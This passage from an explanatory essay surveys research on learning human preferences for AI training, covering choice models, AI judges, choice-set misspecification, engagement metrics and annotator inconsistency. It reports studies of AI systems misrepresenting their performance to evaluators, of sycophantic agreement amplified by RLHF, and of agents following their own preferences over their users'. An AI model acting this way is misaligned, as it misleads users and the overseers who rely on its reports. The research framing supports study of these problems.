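The Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers equal scores in both populations and fits the pairs perfectly. The loop check also passes, because 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. But the usual extension of the formula to larger menus assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it predicts that a third of people will choose answer 3 from all three. That prediction is right for population A but wrong for population B, where nobody chooses answer 3.

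To serve these people well, an assistant would need to know which population it had. In B, it could satisfy everyone by offering a short version and a long one. If it could give only one answer, the half page would be nobody's least favourite. It could also learn more from a single choice in B, because someone who picks the two lines over the half page must also prefer the two lines to the two pages. In A, the chance of that is only two in three.

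### What a third answer adds

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that this is a general problem. They use a probit model, in which the value of each answer varies across people along a bell curve. The values can be correlated, so that people who like one answer tend to like, or dislike, another. For two answers i and j,

Pr(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / sᵢⱼ),

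where μᵢ and μⱼ are the average values of the answers, sᵢⱼ is the standard deviation of the difference between their values, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50 per cent whatever the correlations are.

The problem remains when the averages are unequal. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that with three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations give the same result for every pair. Counting the unknowns partly explains why. Three answers form three pairs, so the comparisons provide three numbers, but the model has four unknowns even after fixing the zero point and the scale, which choices can never determine. With n answers, there are n − 2 more unknowns than pairs.

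Observing people's favourite out of three answers closes the gap. To see how, take everyone who prefers answer 3 to answer 2, and remove those who like answer 3 best of all. The people who remain must rank answer 1 first, 3 second and 2 last. In symbols,

Pr(1, 3, 2) = Pr(3 beats 2) − Pr(3 is chosen from all three).

For population A this gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and for population B it gives 1/2 − 0 = 1/2, the correct shares. The same subtraction recovers the shares of the other five rankings. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that in their model, only one set of averages and correlations fits these shares. With more than three answers, they combine the triples using the pairs the triples have in common.

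The subtraction assumes that each person has a ranking and follows it on every menu. A strong decoy effect would break this assumption, and could lead more people to choose answer 3 from the full menu than from the pair. The formula would then give a negative share, which is impossible. Detecting the problem this way requires choices from the full menu as well as from pairs.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also show that the number of three-way rankings a developer needs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers, and that no method can do much better. But their guarantee includes a factor that exceeds 10¹⁸ even in the most favourable case, so it describes how the data requirement grows, not how many rankings a developer should plan to collect.

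### Sushi, jokes and films

They then tested how well different models predict choices. In each test, they gave the model a person's ranking of four out of six options and had it predict which of the other two the person would prefer. The logit model in the table is the Bradley–Terry formula extended to larger menus, and it ignores correlations.

| Data | Logit | Probit trained on pairs | Probit trained on best-of-three |
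|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, equal averages, strong correlations | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Artificial, equal averages, random correlations | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Artificial, unequal averages, random correlations | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Sushi, ranked in full by every person | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix films with the most ratings | 61% | 56% | 61% |

The results on artificial data match the theory. When the averages are equal, a model trained on pairs does no better than guessing, however strong the correlations are. The results for real people are weaker. The probit model consistently did better when trained on best-of-three choices than on pairs, but it beat the simple logit model on only one set of sushi data, by two percentage points. Some options in these datasets are much more popular than others, so a model can predict fairly well from average popularity alone.

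But prediction accuracy can understate how useful the correlations are. The researchers also used each model to choose the two kinds of sushi a restaurant should serve to please its customers most. The logit model's pair was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to much the same people. The pair from the probit model trained on best-of-three choices had sea urchin instead of fatty tuna. Many people dislike sea urchin, but those who love it tend not to care for tuna, and more people found their favourite on this menu. Offering population B both short and long answers works for the same reason.

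None of these datasets contains AI answers, so the size of the benefit for RLHF is unclear, but the theoretical problem applies there too. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) also argue that two-way comparisons are not enough when annotators differ in ways the developer can't see, and that developers need three-way ones.

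### AI judges and the third answer

Developers often replace human annotators with AI models, which are cheaper. These models can easily compare three or more answers at once, but their ranking of any two answers may then depend on the others.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model. For each prompt, they asked the judge to rank three answers, A, B and C, then replaced C with a fourth answer, D, and checked whether the order of A and B had reversed.

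| Judge | Changed answer listed last | Changed answer listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often the judges would reverse their preference between A and B on an unchanged menu, so some of the reversals may be noise. The order of the answers matters, since the larger model reversed its verdict almost twice as often when the changed answer came first.

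A newer test, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), controlled for noise more carefully by measuring how much a commercial model called Jev varied when given an identical menu and using that as a baseline. Adding one option changed Jev's top choice on 5 to 6 per cent of a set of banking questions. When the new option was a near-copy of an existing one, the top choice changed on 15 per cent of items, and on 31 per cent of closely contested items. An option similar to the wrong answer drew probability away from that answer. This is the opposite of the decoy effect in people, where adding a similar but worse option makes them more likely to choose the original.

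AI judges are unreliable even when they compare answers in pairs. In the Llama tests, 7.6 to 10.8 per cent of the samples contained a cycle or another failure of transitivity. Tripathi and colleagues also gave four AI judges pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well, although one answer in each pair had a feature such as a more confident tone. The judges could declare a tie but did so for at most 7.3 per cent of pairs. When they scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score at least 84.6 per cent of the time. A "no preference" option may therefore reveal few of the hidden ties if the judge is an AI.

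### Telling an AI's preferences from its user's

An AI agent that books hotels or buys groceries for someone also makes choices from menus. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks whether an analyst can tell from those choices whose preferences the agent is following. In the model, the agent follows its user with probability α and otherwise follows preferences of its own. If u(x) and v(x) are the values of option x to the user and the agent, the agent chooses x from menu S with probability

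α · u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) · v(x)/v(S),

where u(S) and v(S) are the total values of everything on the menu. Suleymanov calls α compliance, and the similarity of u and v alignment. An agent with bad preferences can still make good choices if it is highly compliant, but a small drop in compliance could then do a lot of harm.

Each half of the formula satisfies IIA alone but a mixture generally doesn't, and Suleymanov uses this difference to separate the two halves. In one example, the user and the agent choose among three hotels as follows.

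| Menu | User's choice probabilities | Agent's choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| x, y | 3/5, 2/5 | 7/15, 8/15 |
| x, z | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| y, z | 2/3, 1/3 | 8/15, 7/15 |

The agent is equally likely to choose x and y from the full menu, but slightly favours y when z is missing. To measure this violation of IIA, multiply the agent's probability of x on the full menu by its probability of y on the pair, and subtract the same product with x and y swapped:

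1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 1/45.

Next, take the agent's probabilities from the full menu and the user's from the pair, then do it the other way round, and add the two results:

(1/3 × 2/5 − 1/3 × 3/5) + (1/2 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15) = 2/45.

Suleymanov proves that the first number divided by the second is α, which is 1/2 here, so the agent follows its user half the time. Removing that half from the agent's choices leaves probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 on the full menu. The agent's own ranking of the hotels is the reverse of the user's.

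An analyst could not have learned that from the pairs in this example. The pairs also fit an agent that ignores its user completely and values the hotels in the ratio 7 : 8 : 7. Such an agent would choose y from the full menu 36 per cent of the time instead of 33, so the analyst would need about a thousand choices from that menu to tell the two apart with any confidence.

If the analyst can see only the agent's choices, the method needs at least four options, presented in menus of two, three and four. Even then, it recovers two sets of preferences without showing which belongs to the user. An agent that follows its user's preferences three quarters of the time looks the same as one that follows them a quarter of the time if the two sets of preferences are swapped.

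The method also assumes that the mixture is the only reason the agent violates IIA. Llama and Jev changed their choices when the menu changed, but those tests gave no evidence that they were switching between a user's preferences and their own. An analyst could mistake an ordinary effect of position or similarity for a hidden motive. The analyst can partly guard against this by checking that the calculation gives the same α for every pair of menus where IIA fails, as the model requires. If the values differ, the analyst should reject the model.

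### When pairs are enough

If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the annotators' choices from menus of every size, pairwise comparisons contain all the information about those choices. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fitted scores then give the correct probabilities for the pairs in the data. To compare answers that weren't paired directly, the developer also needs a chain of comparisons linking them. But as population B shows, a perfect fit on pairs doesn't establish that the formula holds on larger menus.

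Pairs can also be enough without the formula if the developer knows who made each choice. Suppose everyone in populations A and B compares all three pairs, and the records link each person's choices. The developer can then work out each person's ranking and tell which population is which, as long as people's rankings don't change with the menu. If their choices are noisy, the developer needs repeated comparisons. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task provide information about how strongly that user prefers one answer to another, but notes that they can be hard to get.

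Pairwise comparisons directly measure which of two answers more people would pick, for prompts and people like those in the data. That may be all a developer wants to know, but the comparisons are less suitable for deciding what to show people who want different things, or for predicting what someone would choose from a longer list.

Developers can collect the missing data while keeping their existing comparisons. Saravanan and colleagues suggest gathering repeats on a small subset, and a developer could add some three-answer menus in the same way. Image generators often show several pictures and let the user pick one, so they already collect choices from larger menus.

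## What goes wrong when an AI system misreads the situation in which a choice was made?

When someone picks one of four generated pictures, the developer knows which three she turned down. But most records of behaviour show only what a person did. An AI system that learns from these records has to make assumptions about what else the person could have done and what state she was in at the time, and either assumption can be wrong.

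### Two packs of peanuts

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gave an early formal account of what happens when the learner is wrong about the options a person chose from. In its example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is plain, cheaper and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

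The robot uses a general version of the Bradley–Terry formula. Let θ be one possible account of what the shopper values, and let r(c; θ) be what option c is worth to her on that account. The probability that she chooses c from menu C is

Pr(c | θ, C) = exp(β·r(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′; θ)),

where the sum covers every option c′ on the menu, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. The robot starts with a probability for each account. After seeing her choice, it multiplies each probability by the chance that account gave to the choice, then rescales the results to add up to one.

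Suppose there are only two accounts, which the robot considers equally likely. A style lover values the flashy pack at 2 and the plain one at 0, and a bargain hunter values them the other way round. Buying nothing is worth 0 to both, and β is 1. The menu the robot assumes affects what it learns from a purchase of the flashy pack.

| Assumed menu | Chance that a style lover buys the flashy pack | Chance that a bargain hunter does | Robot's probability that she is a style lover |
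|---|---|---|---|
| Flashy pack only | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Flashy pack or nothing | 88% | 50% | 64% |
| Both packs | 88% | 12% | 88% |

If the flashy pack was the only option she considered, she would have bought it whatever her tastes, and the robot should have learned nothing about them from the purchase. More data makes the mistake worse. After five identical trips, a robot that assumes she saw both packs will put the odds that she is a style lover at more than 20,000 to 1. P* goes wrong in the same way with the supermarket customer who never visits the second aisle.

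### How much harm a wrong menu does

Some of these errors are easy to catch. If the shopper comes home with a brand that isn't on the robot's menu of what the shop stocks, the menu must be wrong, and the robot can fall back on some safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues studied the errors that the shopper's choice doesn't reveal.

The researchers used four grids of 20 by 20 squares, some of them containing lava. A simulated person showed the robot a route that started in the top left corner. The robot was told how much she valued reaching the goal in the bottom right corner, but had to infer how she felt about lava and about each extra step. In each trial, they randomly drew one set of routes for the person to choose from and another for the robot to assume she was choosing from. The robot then inferred her values twice, once from the true set and once from the assumed one. The loss is how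 much less reward the robot earned by acting on the second inference than on the first.

| Could the person choose the best route? | Error in the assumed menu | Robot's confidence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out real options | Tends to be too high | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds unavailable options | Tends to be too low | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | Tends to be too high | −0.001 |
| No | Adds unavailable options | Tends to be too low | 0.23 |
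| No | Both | No clear tendency | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so a wrong menu often made no difference to how well the robot did. A negative loss means the wrong menu helped.

When the best route was open to the person, leaving out available routes had exactly the opposite effect of adding unavailable ones. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors can cancel out. They consider two sets of routes, X and Y, from which the person would pick the same route. The robot earns reward R(X) if it assumes X and R(Y) if it assumes Y. It therefore loses R(X) − R(Y) if it assumes Y when the true set is X, and R(Y) − R(X) if it assumes X when the true set is Y. The average loss is zero when the two cases are equally likely.

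This result is little help in the peanut shop. The proof requires the person to make the same choice from either menu, but a bargain hunter who saw both packs would probably have bought the plain one. It also requires errors in both directions to be equally common, but shoppers overlook products on the shelf far more often than they mistakenly believe a missing product is available.

In the worst case, the robot inferred nearly the opposite of the truth. The person had only two routes, both very bad, and picked the one that crossed slightly less lava. The robot's assumed menu left out the route she had rejected and contained several shorter routes with less lava. She seemed to have deliberately chosen the worst route available, so the robot inferred that she liked both lava and long journeys, when she disliked both. When the assumed menu also included the rejected route, the robot correctly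 inferred that she disliked lava, but it still thought she liked long journeys. The largest loss from the first kind of error was 24.7.

Another test gave the simulated person a more realistic habit. She took "goal" to mean the end of the route, so she considered only routes that finished there, and the one she chose was long and crossed lava. The robot assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Because of that one extra option, it badly misjudged her values and incurred a loss of 0.67.

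Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too large a menu, because the worst inferences happened only when the assumed menu left out an option the person actually had. This would reduce the damage but not prevent it, since the robot in the peanut shop assumed too large a menu and still went wrong. Because most of the menus in these tests were random, the averages don't show how much harm such errors do in practice.

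*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the effect of assuming the wrong choice set as sometimes catastrophic, and examines how accurate a model of human behaviour must be before a system can rely on the values it infers. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, look for a remedy. People teaching a robot can attend to only a few aspects of a task at once, so the researchers' robot asks for comparisons that bear on the neglected aspects and explains what to look for. In simulations where the robot could ask only a few questions, targeting them improved on a standard method by up to 30.8 per cent. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each helped.

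### What the learner knows about the menu

The robot in the shop could have held up both packs and asked the shopper which she wanted. Similarly, when an annotator compares two AI answers, the developer knows which one the annotator rejected, but other kinds of data require more guesswork about the alternatives.

| What the system learns from | What it has to assume |
|---|---|
| A choice between two displayed answers | That the person read and understood both |
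| A demonstration | What else the person could have done, and thought of doing |
| A click | Which other items the person noticed |
| Continued use | What else the person could have done with the time |

Even with both answers on the screen, an annotator may not see everything that matters. For example, a coding agent's report may leave out failed tests. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse evaluators who observe only part of what an AI system did. They prove that, under certain conditions, RLHF is then guaranteed to produce a system that makes its performance look better than it was, goes to excessive lengths to make a good impression, or both. A developer who knows what the evaluators could see can sometimes infer the evaluators' values from their choices. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains however the developer analyses the data.

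### A user of two minds

An AI system can know exactly which options a person had and still misjudge the state they were in when they chose. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. Refilling the bowl would be safer if it had held salad.

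In their model, a user scrolls through a feed one item at a time. She has an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is in front of her, and a considered side, which thinks ahead. Four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to her considered side while it is still interested.
- W is what she could get from spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that her considered side is still interested.
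- p is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive side, so that she moves on to the next one without deciding to.

Her considered side stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. It then wants to leave, but can't until an item fails to hook her. That adds an average of p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs her W. So, on average,

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

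benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

She can predict the average benefit, and she doesn't visit the platform if it is negative.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the platform starts choosing items that are harder to stop scrolling through.

| Chance that an item hooks her | Average session | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 items | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 items | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 items | 0 |
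| 9/10 | She stays away | 0 |

If a platform measures only session length, its service to the user will appear to keep improving until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only p, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit.

Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If nothing hooks her and q rises to 0.9, her average session is again 10 items, but her benefit is 10 instead of zero. Hooks aren't always bad either, because gripping items may be worth more. If v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, her benefit is highest when p is about 0.55. Her sessions are longest when p is about 0.9, but by then her benefit has again fallen to zero.

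Time spent can be a misleading measure of benefit even for a user with no impulsive side. Suppose a platform replaces short instructional videos with a long series that covers the same ground. The user now watches 10 items instead of 5, and the value of each falls from 3 to 1.5. If the time each item takes is worth 1 to her elsewhere, her viewing doubles but her net benefit falls from 10 to 5.

The platform in this model aims only to help its users, not to make a profit. It fails because it assumes that people do what is best for them. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves assume that the preferences of a user's considered side are the ones that count. Their model works out the consequences of that assumption but does not establish that it is true.

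### Data that would expose the problem

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell the two kinds of 10-item session apart. The platform could ask people how long they had wanted to stay. The user with no hooks would report no unwanted items, and the one with p = 5/6 would report five on average. The platform could also ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises and then falls as sessions get longer, the feed is probably valuable but hard to leave.

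The system could count visitors as well as minutes. When items become harder to stop scrolling through, the people who still visit stay longer, but those with better things to do stop coming. Another test is to insert a break into the feed, which gives people who are only hooked a chance to leave. Those who are still interested will carry on. The delays in the social media experiment gave people a similar chance to leave.

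None of these measures is a good target by itself. For instance, a platform could eliminate regretted time by driving away all its users. Surveys also produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them mainly to check when time spent is a reliable guide.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, deal with a hidden option and a conflicted chooser together. In their model, a person chooses between a platform's recommendations and something else she could be doing, which the platform doesn't observe. She picks whatever has the highest score,

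λ × lasting value + (1 − λ) × temptation,

where λ is the weight she gives to lasting value. Recommending only worthwhile films doesn't work in this model, because she may not watch them. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it four months later, unwatched, then finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. The best recommendation also depends on the alternative. Someone who would otherwise scroll through junk may need a fairly tempting film, while a student who should be revising may be better off with no recommendation.

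Anwar and colleagues combine people's choices with their ratings to separate value from temptation. They assume that people give more weight to lasting value when they rate something than when they choose it. In simulations and tests on film ratings, their method did better than methods that ignore temptation. But if people also rate tempting things too highly, the ratings will correct only part of the error.

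### Do people reward AI answers for agreeing with them?

These problems should be smaller for an AI assistant than for a feed. A user usually has to write a message before each answer, which works like a break after every item. And a developer who trains on comparisons isn't directly rewarding time spent. But annotators' choices also depend on the state they are in. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, warns that their judgements may get worse as they tire, or change with their mood and the examples they have just seen.

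People may also prefer an answer because it flatters them. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic when it agrees with a user it should correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people reward this. They used an AI grader to score how much each answer agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons, then checked whether people had chosen the answer that agreed more.

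| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers playing the user | Users of a public website | Annotators in five countries |
| Chosen answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Chosen answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

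In all three sets, the two answers most often agreed with the user to the same degree. The preference for agreement was small overall and often strongest where the user was right, which is where an assistant ought to agree. This counts against the simple theory that assistants flatter people because annotators generally like flattery. The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose users often favoured answers that endorsed invalid claims about morals or relationships.

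The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92 per cent of a test set, so its mistakes probably don't account for the overall pattern. But the study can't show why people chose as they did. They may have chosen answers that agreed with a valid claim because those answers were more likely to be accurate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also didn't train a model on these comparisons to see whether it became sycophantic.

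Training can turn a small bias into a large one, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Suppose a user holds a false belief, and annotators prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it 60 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing answers then score about 0.405 points more. If the penalty for drifting from the original model has a strength of 0.2, training in the ideal case then raises the odds of agreeing by a factor of

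exp(0.405/0.2) ≈ 7.6.

A model that agreed 20 per cent of the time before training would agree about 65 per cent of the time afterwards. If annotators favoured correction by the same margin, agreement would fall to about 3 per cent.

The direction of the bias on each question matters more than its average size. Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer. For each question, public reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

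They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the same person asks the question and judges the answers, since that person may share the mistake. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits this idea, because its users write their own questions, but the three sets differ in many other ways.

Human comparisons may not be the main source of inappropriate agreement either. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points without further training.

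### What studies of chatbot overuse can show

Two studies from 2026 describe people who use chatbots in ways they regret or can't control. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive use and found three patterns: escaping into role play, treating the chatbot as a companion, and endlessly pursuing questions. People reported relapses and conflict with the rest of their lives. The researchers searched for posts about addiction, so the study shows what some people experience but not how common it is or whether chatbots caused it. Critics of the idea of chatbot addiction say there is too little evidence of lasting harm.

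Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated methods to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or replace the user's own judgement and actions. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some people consulted Claude compulsively, even about whether to eat or shower first.

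In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Some users who sent personal messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Users may therefore give a thumbs-up to a response they later regret. However, the study looked at each conversation separately, so we can't tell from it how many of the approving users later changed their minds.

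Regret is also an incomplete test. Most users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed still held those beliefs and expressed no regret, so surveys designed to find unwanted use would miss them.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. A developer who relied on the first ratings would have overestimated the later appeal of warmth almost threefold.

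Yet people who used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better. This resembles the gap between wanting and liking in research on addictive drugs, though the effects were much milder. Because the experiment set the schedule, it can't show whether people left to themselves would overuse a warm chatbot.

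### When a system shapes the choices it learns from

An AI system in use changes people's menus, and perhaps their tastes. If the developer trains the next version on their choices, the process can feed itself:

1. The system learns from what people chose.
2. It offers them more of the same.
3. They choose from what it offers, and may come to want it more.
4. The next version learns from those choices.

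Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally and clicks at random on songs from a list of ten. By chance, the first list contains six jazz songs, so about 60 per cent of her clicks go to jazz. A system that treats clicks as a direct measure of taste concludes that she prefers jazz and puts eight jazz songs on the next list. Now about 80 per cent of her clicks go to jazz, which seems to confirm the mistake. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) analysed this kind of feedback loop with a model of users who know only part of an item's value before they try it. As its title indicates, the loop makes people's choices more alike and leaves them worse off.

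The listener clicked on the same share of the jazz songs as of the folk songs, so she has shown no preference between them. The system wrongly infers one because it ignores how many songs of each kind were on the list, which is another case of choice set misspecification. A developer who keeps the lists can correct the error.

Changes in taste are harder to correct. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warmer chatbot made people want AI companionship more, while a single conversation had no clear effect a month later. People who felt sadder about saying goodbye to the chatbot were also keener to seek AI companionship in future, especially if they had used a warmer version. These results are consistent with use creating demand, but the link between sadness and later demand is only a correlation. The researchers didn't retrain the chatbot on participants' choices, so they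 observed only part of the feedback loop.

Sharma and colleagues found a possible sign of a loop in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk increased, most sharply around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the increase. Different people may also have started leaving ratings, users may have come to trust AI more, or newer models may have behaved differently, but the data can't separate these explanations.

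A developer could test whether the system had changed people's tastes by randomly giving some users a different version and comparing what the two groups later choose. This would not show whether the change was good for them. Someone who seeks out a warm chatbot after a month with one may have discovered something she values or picked up a habit she would rather not have, and her later choices could be the same in both cases.

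## Which human comparisons should count when training an AI system?

Developers have to train on the comparisons they have, even if they can't tell whether an annotator misread an answer, changed her mind or had no preference. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to leave a steady job to open a bakery. Answer A is encouraging, and answer B goes through the costs. Ten annotators compare the answers twice, a week apart. Four choose A both times, two choose B both times, and four choose A and then B.

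What a reward model learns from these 20 judgments depends on how the developer handles them. The scores below come from the Bradley–Terry formula.

| What the developer does | Judgments used | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every comparison | 12 for A, 8 for B | A scores 0.41 higher |
| Discards the annotators who switched | 8 for A, 4 for B | A scores 0.69 higher |
| Models the error, assuming that first impressions overrate encouragement | 4 for A, 6 for B | B scores 0.41 higher |
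| Models the error, assuming that people had lost interest by the second week | 8 for A, 2 for B | A scores 1.39 higher |
| Collects judgments under more conditions | These 20 and the new ones | It depends on the new judgments |
| Leaves the answers unranked | None | Nothing from this pair |

Discarding the people who switched resembles Goldin and Reck's use of employees who ignore the default. It has the same weakness, because the people who switched may want different things from the rest. If the developer models the error instead, either answer can come out ahead, depending on which week's judgments the developer distrusts. The developer can't tell which week to distrust from the judgments alone, and needs other evidence, such as how long people spent reading each time.

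Some researchers would make the correction when they ask the questions. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues for agreeing on rules of rational choice in advance. One method it describes records that a person prefers A to C as soon as she has chosen A over B and B over C. This keeps cycles out of her record, but she is never asked to compare A and C, so the developer won't find out whether she would have chosen C.

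A reward model can't leave two answers unranked, so a developer can only drop the pair or label it 50/50, which teaches the model that the answers tie. *RENEW* (2026) compared these two treatments on mazes and puzzles and found only small, inconsistent differences. That finding may not apply to the annotators who switched, because the pairs in the study were true ties and these annotators weren't indifferent on either occasion.

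A developer could instead use a model that doesn't force answers into a single ranking, but *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) explains that this takes more data. If people's preferences fit a single set of scores, a reward model can estimate an answer's score from every comparison that includes it. A model that treats each pair separately learns about a pair only from direct comparisons of those two answers.

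### Do errors average out?

The usual reason for keeping every comparison is that mistakes cancel out in a large dataset, but this doesn't apply to mistakes that most people make. *LLMAdBench* (2026) repeatedly split a collection of human judgments about advertising in AI answers into random halves and measured people's overall preferences in each. The reliability score was about 0.97 out of 1, which gives the argument some support but doesn't rule out shared mistakes, because those would appear in both halves.

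How consistent a person's judgments are depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the answers in the opposite order. No rating changed by more than one point.

People give less stable answers to questions about what they like. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two replies to their own past ChatGPT questions, one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten people repeated their comparisons three days later and favoured the same reply 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called a reply "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better", although with only 75 comparisons this difference could be chance. The paper then used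 only the strong preferences, 291 of 673, to build its reward model. A mistake about a slight preference does a user little harm, but a model trained without slight preferences can't learn when users barely care.

### Filtering inconsistent annotators

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether annotators' responses are preferences at all before combining them. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people will answer a political question on which they have no opinion, and answer it differently months later. Ghafouri and colleagues call these responses non-attitudes and would exclude them or give them less weight. They would treat preferences that people construct on the spot with caution, and would fix the task when a response reflects confusion about it.

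Ghafouri and colleagues' first dataset, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot replies. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of these 44 inconsistent cases (57 per cent) as non-attitudes, mostly because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. PRISM collects ratings during conversations, so a greeting's score may partly reflect what else was on the screen.

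In the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent except for wording. People's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

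For their main result, however, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different definition of inconsistency. They grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency = (variance of her ratings within the theme) / (average variance of random sets of her ratings of the same size).

A ratio well below 1 means she rates requests on the same theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means her ratings vary as much within the theme as they do in general. The researchers then split the annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half.

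Li and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of requests and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points. Their detailed results suggest smaller effects. Mean ratings differ by 13.19 points between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so discarding the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. To measure flips, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 of 150 verdicts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. The 18.6 per cent figure seems to add these together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 per cent. Filtering alone would flip 17, or about 11 per cent. They also deliberately included many borderline requests, so verdicts would probably flip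 less often in ordinary data.

### Does consistency show that a judgment is valid?

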